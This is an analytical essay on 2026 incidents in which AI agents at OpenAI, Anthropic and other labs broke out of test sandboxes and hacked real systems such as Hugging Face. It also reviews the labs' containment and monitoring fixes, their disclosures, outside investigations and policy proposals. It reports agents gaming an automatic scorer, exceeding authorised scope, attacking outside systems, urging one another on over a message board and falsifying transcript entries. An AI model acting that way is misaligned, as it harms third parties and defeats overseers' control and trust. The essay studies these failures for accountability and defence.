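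OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Jingxuan He, who helped develop the ExploitGym test at the University of California, Berkeley, told Doan and Anderson (*Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*) that models had cheated on the test before but had kept to the sandbox and the material provided. An outsider could therefore have been surprised in July, but OpenAI's staff had less excuse because some of them had seen agents on the internet in May.

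### A contractor's word, and a late review

Neither Anthropic nor the contractor Irregular had checked that the test environment was offline, and Claude then used basic techniques to break into outside systems.

Anthropic hardly disputes this. It agreed that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

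Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first has the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that the task can be solved, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for a way around them.
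- The prompt gives limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.
- A live monitor ends any run that leaves its permitted scope and alerts a person.

Several of these steps would have taken little effort in April. Mowshowitz had complained that neither lab first let its models try their best to break out. This is only partly fair to Anthropic, which had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but had not checked its contractors' sandboxes the same way.

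The same oversight delayed the discovery. Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in early April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic did not search the old transcripts until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to.

Gregory Allen, who used to direct strategy and policy at the US Defense Department's AI centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found the break-ins because it started looking, and that nobody knows how widespread autonomous AI hacking is. The law firm Lowenstein cautioned at the time that two labs' disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern.

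Later disclosures support Allen. Meta and Google had break-ins too, and Anthropic found an older one that its first search had missed. But most of these cases came from one contractor's tests, so the incidents at the four labs are not four independent pieces of evidence about how labs run their own tests.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI organised its response into four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

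Containment means running high-risk code inside virtual machines, which isolate it more firmly from the host computer. Two independent sets of network limits restrict what the code can reach, so breaking one should not let the code out. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly, which is close to what Horatau and others wanted.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now requires a monitoring system to examine the model's written reasoning in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can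 establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The alignment work includes rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible. The new incident response rules are meant to specify who must hear about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

On paper, this answers most of the criticism, but some of the work was still unfinished in August, including the tools for shutting down evaluations across the whole company. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, suggested a test for any organisation, which is whether it can spot an AI operating inside its network and shut it down quickly. In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI spotted the AI within minutes but did not shut it down quickly, because its automatic shutdown failed.

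### Poor security or misaligned models?

The criticisms so far concern containment, monitoring and the labs' decisions. Some people think the main problem is instead that the models attacked real companies in the first place.

Horatau calls the Hugging Face breach a major operational security failure rather than a result about AI capability, since what the agents achieved depended on the environment as much as on the model. The Next Web reports in *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that security researchers who studied the attack found the techniques old and the agents noisy. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, says companies shouldn't base their controls on predictions of what a model will do, because nobody can list everything it might try. They can instead control the boundary around the model.

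Mowshowitz agrees that infrastructure and supervision failed, but argues in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the failure of alignment training matters most. In his view, a model has already failed when it tries to attack a target it should know is real, whether or not the attack succeeds. If he is right, better containment reduces the number of successful attacks without removing their cause, and a more capable model may later get past it.

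The best support for this second view comes from the agents' own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Finding answers to the test was only part of their motive. The agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They feared that it would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't check for this, so the days of extra effort gained them nothing.

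Enthusiasm for the assigned task doesn't seem to fully explain this behaviour. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to trying to solve its problem. Another paused over the harm it might do, then continued after a different agent sent it a message saying "GO". Yet some agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". Agents in the same situation could evidently recognise that the attack was wrong, so the ones that went ahead can't all have been confused about that.

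This evidence is one-sided because METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI let them examine the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of the safeguards. They therefore could not produce evidence on whether ordinary precautions would have stopped the agents.

Part of the dispute is about what "misaligned" means. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, stresses that the system didn't set any high-level goals of its own. It was trying to cheat on a test that people had given it. In Luta Security's *OpenFace*, the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, likewise describes a model doing what it was told in ways nobody anticipated. Mowshowitz could accept both descriptions, because pursuing an assigned goal by forbidden means is also a failure of alignment. Marcus also expects more incidents of this type and doubts that anyone's guardrails will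 reliably prevent them.

Both labs have evidence that training contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind its research model. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned rewards, which encouraged more of them.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on this summer's incidents, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much such rewards contributed to the actual break-ins. A further limitation is that another AI model simulated all the systems being attacked.

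If poor practice is the root cause of the incidents, they should cluster in badly built tests and become rare once labs isolate and monitor those tests properly. If the models are the root cause, labs should keep seeing attempts even in well-isolated tests, and problems should also appear when nobody asked a model to hack anything.

Each prediction has some support so far. The break-ins in Irregular's tests fit the first, since they depended on a connection that should have been closed. The Medicare case fits the second, because OpenAI's agent had an ordinary research task and got around a restriction on a website it was free to visit.

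It is less clear how much instructions can help. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope, and OpenAI's hundredfold drop also suggests that instructions help. But according to Gallagher and colleagues, the security company Dreadnode found that telling models not to cheat on hacking tests doesn't reliably work. And if models overstepped in 10 percent of 100,000 runs, a hundredfold drop would still leave 100 cases.

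An engineer who blames poor practice for the incidents will cut tests off from the internet, give each agent separate credentials and put someone in charge of shutting tests down. Someone who blames the models will want to fix the training tasks that reward cheating, and perhaps abandon a model that has learned bad behavior from them, as OpenAI did with its research model.

The engineering explanation accounts better for why outsiders got hurt in the hacking tests, and its remedies are easier to verify. Anyone with access can check whether a sandbox reaches the internet, but there is no equally simple check for what a model will do under pressure. Cutting the connection only works for tests, though. Many agents that labs sell are useful because they can browse, log in and act on other people's systems, so their safety has to depend partly on how the model behaves.

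Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Booth that labs need stronger containment and should also prepare for the possibility that best practice isn't enough. That seems right to me, and the two labs are at least trying to do both.

### Does safety lag behind capability?

Critics often make the more general complaint that safety work is falling behind what the models can do. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". The labs partly agree. Anthropic concluded in April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it would need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in several areas.

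To show that the gap between capability and safety is growing, researchers would have to measure both several times, since one bad month can only reveal that a gap exists. Capability is easier to measure because they can run successive models on the same simulated networks. For safety, they would need figures such as the share of risky runs monitored live, how long staff take to notice and stop a violation, and how often a model escapes when testers ask it to try.

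The incidents provide only limited evidence of how quickly labs detect and respond to problems. Anthropic took about three months to discover its April break-ins. OpenAI shut down its test in July, about eight weeks after first seeing agents on the internet, but noticed the September violation in only 15 minutes. If anything, that suggests detection has improved, though it is one case at a lab that had just had a serious incident.

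Anthropic's training work provides more direct evidence of a lag. By spring 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for roughly a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use, citing problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. Even afterward, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

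The labs could have done more in most of these incidents, so "lag" is too generous a word if it suggests that the models had outrun anything they could do. Checking whether a machine is online is an old and easy task. OpenAI already had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning, and its staff had received a warning. The clearest exception is the package server, where the models found flaws that its developer and OpenAI's testing had missed.

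## How open were the labs about the incidents, and who could check?

Outsiders could criticise OpenAI for letting its test continue after the June alert only because OpenAI eventually told them about the alert. When the company first admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, on 21 July, outsiders had much less information.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thanked Hugging Face that day "for the partnership on this", according to The National. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". By her account, Hugging Face caught someone breaking in and then found out it was OpenAI, so there had been no partnership. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote that lawyers, not the marketing team, would have written the press release after a criminal hack.

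Gebru was about half right about who discovered OpenAI's involvement, since each company had found its own evidence of it by 20 July. Still, "partnership" is an odd word for two companies sharing their findings after one company's software broke into the other's systems.

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that the announcement also didn't give the date of the attack, list everything the agents had done or explain which internal controls had failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, wanted "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge knew about the hacking, or whether the agents working under it had drifted away from its goals.

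Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and then publicly called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million in computing power for building cyber defences.

OpenAI answered that it was still investigating, which was reasonable in the first week. It presented some findings at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report on 26 August. Hugging Face had published a detailed account on 29 July, with code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost all text and left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. However, OpenAI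 had to reconstruct about two months of agent activity, while Hugging Face had to reconstruct a few days.

### What outsiders can't see

In Fortune, Toner (2026) argued that the missing details were part of a larger problem. The public knew about the breach only because two companies chose to talk about it. US policy focused on testing models before release, but labs use their most advanced models internally long before that, and outsiders know almost nothing about how they do so. Toner proposed running the usual pre-release tests on a lab's best internal models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

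OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so a check tied to release dates would have missed it. The breach therefore supports the diagnosis, but it gives less support to the proposed remedy of more capability tests. The attack happened during such a test, and running more of them wouldn't let outsiders know when one had gone wrong.

Irregular's tests allow an unusually clean comparison of how labs behave when disclosure is voluntary. All the labs knew about the break-ins by late July. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed theirs by 5 August, but Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, until the Wall Street Journal had reported its break-ins. Google says it made sure the affected companies knew.

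In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't tell even the victim until 30 days after discovering the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long". OpenAI said it needed to establish the facts. That might justify delaying a public report, but a short private warning that something may have happened requires far less certainty, and it would have let the agency start checking its own logs.

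By late September OpenAI was sending such notices in batches. According to Mowshowitz, it had notified dozens of organisations and published anonymised summaries of what its models had done. He complained that the company kept releasing this material on Friday afternoons. OpenAI's policy is to give each organisation the facts and let it decide whether and when to go public.

There are good reasons for some of this restraint. A victim may still be repairing its systems, and publishing details of an unfixed flaw can help other attackers. That risk applied to the package server's flaw, which OpenAI had reported to the developer in early July. But these reasons only justify withholding technical details and names for a while. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July and left the technical account for later, and OpenAI's anonymised summaries show that a company can disclose an incident without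 exposing the victim.

Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, objected to leaving the decision to the victim. Arnold said that reporting systems in other fields allow 90 days at most and almost never defer to the victim, partly because the company at fault could bribe or threaten the victim. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did either. But a victim has other reasons to stay quiet, such as embarrassment, and other organisations may need the warning.

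Some details came from outsiders rather than the labs. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to hack the US Education Department's website. The New York Times reported this, and also that agents had taken Census Bureau data using login credentials they found online. OpenAI had said that its agents' dealings with US government sites involved no breach, which is hard to reconcile with using somebody else's credentials.

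The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own test and held the logs, so the public didn't have to wait for a lab's account. It published a report on 4 August, a week after noticing the agents' unauthorised actions. Anthropic, the second lab in that test, published its own analysis on 23 October. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its authorisation in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Earlier coverage had mentioned no real-world harm. The later account is more worrying, but it doesn't necessarily contradict that coverage, since not every effect is a harm.

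### More than the law required

The labs' defenders can fairly reply that the labs published most of this voluntarily. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, whose author discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, points out that OpenAI had no duty to reveal so much and that it also chose to invite outside researchers in.

How much credit a lab deserves for disclosing an incident depends on whether it could have kept it secret. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden its role for long. Anthropic probably could have kept its break-ins secret, since the first two organisations it reached hadn't noticed anything, but it published within a week of identifying them.

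OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs, but no rule required that search, either. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other internal work. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The second search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

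The first search missed the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while assembling files to share with METR. So preparing for outside review exposed a gap before METR had reviewed anything, which is some of the best evidence from these incidents that scrutiny helps. It also shows why a company's assurance that it has searched everything is more credible when an outsider checks the list.

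Outsiders also depend on a lab's interpretation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked that back. Readers with only the July account had no way to dispute it, because Anthropic held the transcripts.

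### Six days at OpenAI

The most ambitious attempt at outside checking was the investigation by METR and Redwood Research. METR had just published its view of what such an investigation needs, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI agreed to an investigation much closer to the narrower one.

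| What METR proposed | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
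| Searching training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Judging whether the planned fixes address the cause | Out of scope |

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. The original plan was for two days, starting on 29 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They could read the agents' logs only on the premises, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

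OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later takeover of part of OpenAI's research systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement ruled out asking whether the breach was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

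The late cut-off is probably the most serious of these limits. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it, according to the New York Times article republished by The Indian Express. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that the public evidence could not rule out that agents had set up lasting hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI, though he doubts they did. The outside investigators had no mandate to find out, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those days.

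OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators could say whether there were still important redactions they hadn't been allowed to describe, and they reported none. They did flag a redaction about how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it.

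Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network objected that this was not an independent investigation, and the terms alone make that hard to dispute. OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose the dates, supplied the records, could cut the text and will decide whether to invite anyone next time. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth roughly $400,000, and they wrote in a footnote that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doesn't accept trade secrets as an excuse for limiting access, since outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also have secrets to protect.

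OpenAI calls the work independent, but its terms support at most the claim that the investigators reached their own conclusions about the material they were given.

Those conclusions were still useful. Until the report came out, nearly everyone believed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, including Platformer's author, who admitted the mistake. The investigators corrected this belief and described the instructions that the agents had received, which OpenAI's own report did not include.

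Repeated access made a large difference. At first, OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. By the last visit, the team had nearly 1,200, chosen only because the agent had used the message board. To check for gaps, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. According to Greenblatt, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. Cotra said they understood the agents' complex organisation only on their final day, in mid-August. If OpenAI had kept to two days of access, the report would presumably have been wrong about important things, and the team may well have learned more with longer than six.

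The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time available, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read them and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Wijk found it "very credulous", as it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The team caught several errors late and expects that others remain. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though apparently only in small trials.

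A different model might have been less lenient toward the models it was reviewing, but it wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because METR had previously found AI agents unreliable at this sort of analysis. More time and more people would have helped more, and OpenAI could have provided both. An OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement that the company would use what it had learned to better support future investigations.

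### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has also examined Anthropic's published arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic held that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal it if the risk were higher. This reassurance won't last long, because labs are working hardest to increase capability.

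METR based its review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its effort "relatively lightweight". Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. That speaks well of Anthropic, because the review is unflattering. The veto is still a problem, because if a company uses one, the public may never learn that the review existed.

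In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the risk from models that automate research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR got much more access for its next review of the subject, including extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could now disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

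### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October drew so much attention because outside evaluators need staff who will talk to them. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

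The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI maintains that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

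The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and an employee can break it while trying to give an evaluator what it needs. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissal was justified, since they have seen neither the messages nor the rule. Whoever was right, employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR now have a good reason to say less.

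David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned the same week. According to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson argued that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough and that new rules wouldn't suffice without a change of culture. Weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI for letting its employees be "remarkably loud".

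### Evaluators inside the labs

By then both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and is paying for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while having other significant business with it. Anthropic says it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, and that the standards for access and funding aren't settled.

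OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in November. All four are research organisations with relevant experience, so the terms are more of a problem than the choice of evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complained that OpenAI can in many cases approve team members and choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

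Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer investigation in some ways. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what employees tell it unless it can verify the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

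## What do civil-liberties and consumer groups argue?

Civil-liberties and consumer groups have no staff inside the labs, so they base their arguments on what the labs and evaluators publish. They agree that the companies failed in 2026 but differ over what lawmakers should do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, draws a fairly narrow conclusion.

### EFF's case for ordinary rules

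Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly argued in *EFF to Lawmakers* (September 2026) that longstanding security practices, such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring, could have prevented the Hugging Face breach or limited the damage. They want any new legislation to focus on the risks the incidents demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take "unreasonable risks with the public's security".

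EFF followed this in November with a policy framework that was blunter about the companies. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) write that some of the world's largest technology companies failed to take basic precautions when testing AI on internet-connected systems. They argue that those precautions would probably have prevented the breaches. They also blame poor monitoring for developers' noticing most of the incidents long afterwards.

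The labs' delays in finding incidents support the complaint about monitoring. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach. The claim about prevention is harder to support. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues cite the reports by OpenAI and METR, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't let it assess the safeguards, so the support has to come from OpenAI's own account. The Medicare case also supports only the complaint about monitoring, since the agent needed internet access for its task.

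The proposal in EFF's September post covers any developer or deployer that runs a test or task with "a high likelihood of causing harm". Coverage under California's law depends instead on the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue. EFF's approach has a clear advantage for incidents like these because it covers models that the lab never means to release. It would presumably also cover a contractor such as Irregular, which runs other companies' models.

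To follow the two practices that EFF names, a lab preparing a hacking test would need a sandbox strong enough for that particular model and monitoring that catches a violation while staff can still stop it. OpenAI's July test did not meet either requirement.

"High likelihood" would have to be measured across a whole test, because a rule applied to each run separately would miss almost everything that went wrong in 2026. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, so a single run was very unlikely to cause harm. But labs do thousands of runs, and at that rate a batch of 10,000 would have about a 35 percent chance of at least one break-in, if the runs were independent.

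EFF applies its preference for demonstrated risks to AI legislation in general. In its guide *Generative AI Policy Must Be Precise, Careful, and Practical*, EFF asks people who propose a new rule to explain why it would work better than existing ones that have failed, and asks whether the harm is documented or speculative. It gives the example of social media, where politicians spent years raising alarms about mental health with little supporting research, which made it hard to design a suitable rule. It also mentions encryption, where law enforcement has raised hypothetical or unproven concerns in the name of online safety.

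### Government as a source of risk

EFF also worries about what governments will do with powerful models. Matthew Guariglia, a senior policy analyst at EFF, testified about this to a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 4 June, a month before the Hugging Face breach.

In written testimony, Guariglia (2026) argued that governments must not adopt powerful new technologies without strong safeguards for constitutional rights. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted the testimony. The Pentagon had demanded that the company make its technology available for all purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposes that use because it would make existing violations of civil liberties much worse. EFF also objects to the secrecy involved, because the public and lawmakers can't find out when a model has made a mistake, and the companies' proprietary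 technology is itself a black box.

Guariglia connected this to security, since an agency that learns of a software flaw may keep it from the affected parties to use it for surveillance later. Guariglia cited EternalBlue, which originated with the US National Security Agency and which criminals and foreign states later exploited. Guariglia also criticised the government for labelling companies a supply chain risk when they refuse to allow surveillance.

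Two days before the hearing, President Trump ordered officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models, according to *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). EFF's concern applies directly to such a scheme, because a model that finds unknown flaws is useful both to people who repair software and to people who spy through it. If the process is classified, outsiders can't tell whether anyone reports the flaws to the people who could fix them.

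Later that month, Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and possibly unconstitutional. EFF and its allies had filed a court brief against the Pentagon's actions towards Anthropic. EFF defended Anthropic against the government in June and criticised AI companies' security in September. These positions are consistent because in both cases EFF objected to power that nobody adequately checks.

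### Public Citizen and the call for an investigation

Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, argues that the incidents show self-regulation cannot work. It made this case in an open letter to Congress and in a statement responding to the Open Security AI Alliance, an industry initiative.

EFF criticizes labs' practices, and a lab could meet much of that criticism by building better sandboxes and monitoring them properly. Public Citizen objects to who makes the decisions, so another promise from the same lab, however good, would not address its complaint.

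Ten members of the House of Representatives from both parties made a similar argument in September. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that they asked Congress to ensure robust monitoring and independent oversight, and refused to rely on the companies' "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern".

Other groups wanted the government to investigate first. On 30 July, the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI led a coalition of AI policy, safety and research organisations in writing to the Trump administration. According to MeriTalk, they asked the government to work with outside auditors on an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The investigation would establish how the breach happened, judge whether the safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate, and recommend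 ways to prevent another one.

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research didn't meet this request because its terms excluded much of what the coalition wanted examined. A government investigation could have a wider scope.

It would also depend on a government that takes the problem seriously. In September, Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. EFF's description of the administration's approach is another reason to be cautious about putting the administration in charge. Outside auditors would help only if they could publish findings the administration disliked. Congress could also investigate, and FedScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley was already leading an inquiry into the breach.

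The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, is concerned about what a law would cover. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. The July breach involved such a use, and the argument is consistent with EFF's focus on dangerous tests and tasks.

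The Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil-liberties group, joined OpenAI and two other companies on a panel about catastrophic AI risk on 1 December, according to *AI Cybersecurity Risks Put Pressure on Next Congress to Establish Safeguards* (Keith, 2026). The table omits the group because joining a panel isn't the same as taking a position. A dash in the table means that the statements described above don't cover the subject, and doesn't imply support or opposition.

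| Group | Diagnosis | Remedy | Catastrophic-risk arguments | Government power, surveillance and open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Labs skipped longstanding security practices and monitored their tests poorly | Laws that address demonstrated risks and close gaps in existing law | Speculative harm is a poor basis for rules | Opposes AI for mass surveillance; worries about secrecy and agencies that withhold software flaws |
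| Public Citizen | Self-regulation cannot work | Action by Congress | — | — |
| Coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI | Nobody independent has established what failed | Government investigation with outside auditors | — | — |
| Brennan Center | Risky uses happen behind closed doors as well as after release | Safeguards that cover both | — | — |

### Would ordinary precautions be enough?

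EFF has support among security specialists. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that experts see real risks in these models but think people can test and largely control them with established security and policy measures.

Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's case with OpenAI's, and Anthropic's supports this better. A checklist would have caught Anthropic's open connection, but it could not have included the flaw in OpenAI's case, because nobody knew about it.

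Even if good practice would have prevented every breach in 2026, it might not be enough for later models. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox has two independent barriers and that a model gets through each in one run out of 1,000. It gets through both in one run out of a million. A better model that gets through each barrier ten times as often would get through both 100 times as often, or once in 10,000 runs. Adding barriers is very effective against a given model, but the protection shrinks quickly as models improve, so the same precautions, even if followed perfectly, would allow more breaches.

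Some authors think some risk will remain whatever the labs do. The security engineer Eric Rescorla, who writes as ekr (2026), says nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely, since any input from a third party could be malicious. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI creates a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Porcaro cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to breach the institute's test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible benchmark.

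Porcaro proposes borrowing from the American law on ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, under which people generally pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. EFF's phrase "unreasonable risks" suggests a more lenient standard, under which a careful lab might owe nothing to a company that its agents broke into. Labs would be liable under either standard for most of the 2026 incidents, because they weren't careful enough. The outcomes would differ if a lab did everything right and its model still got out.

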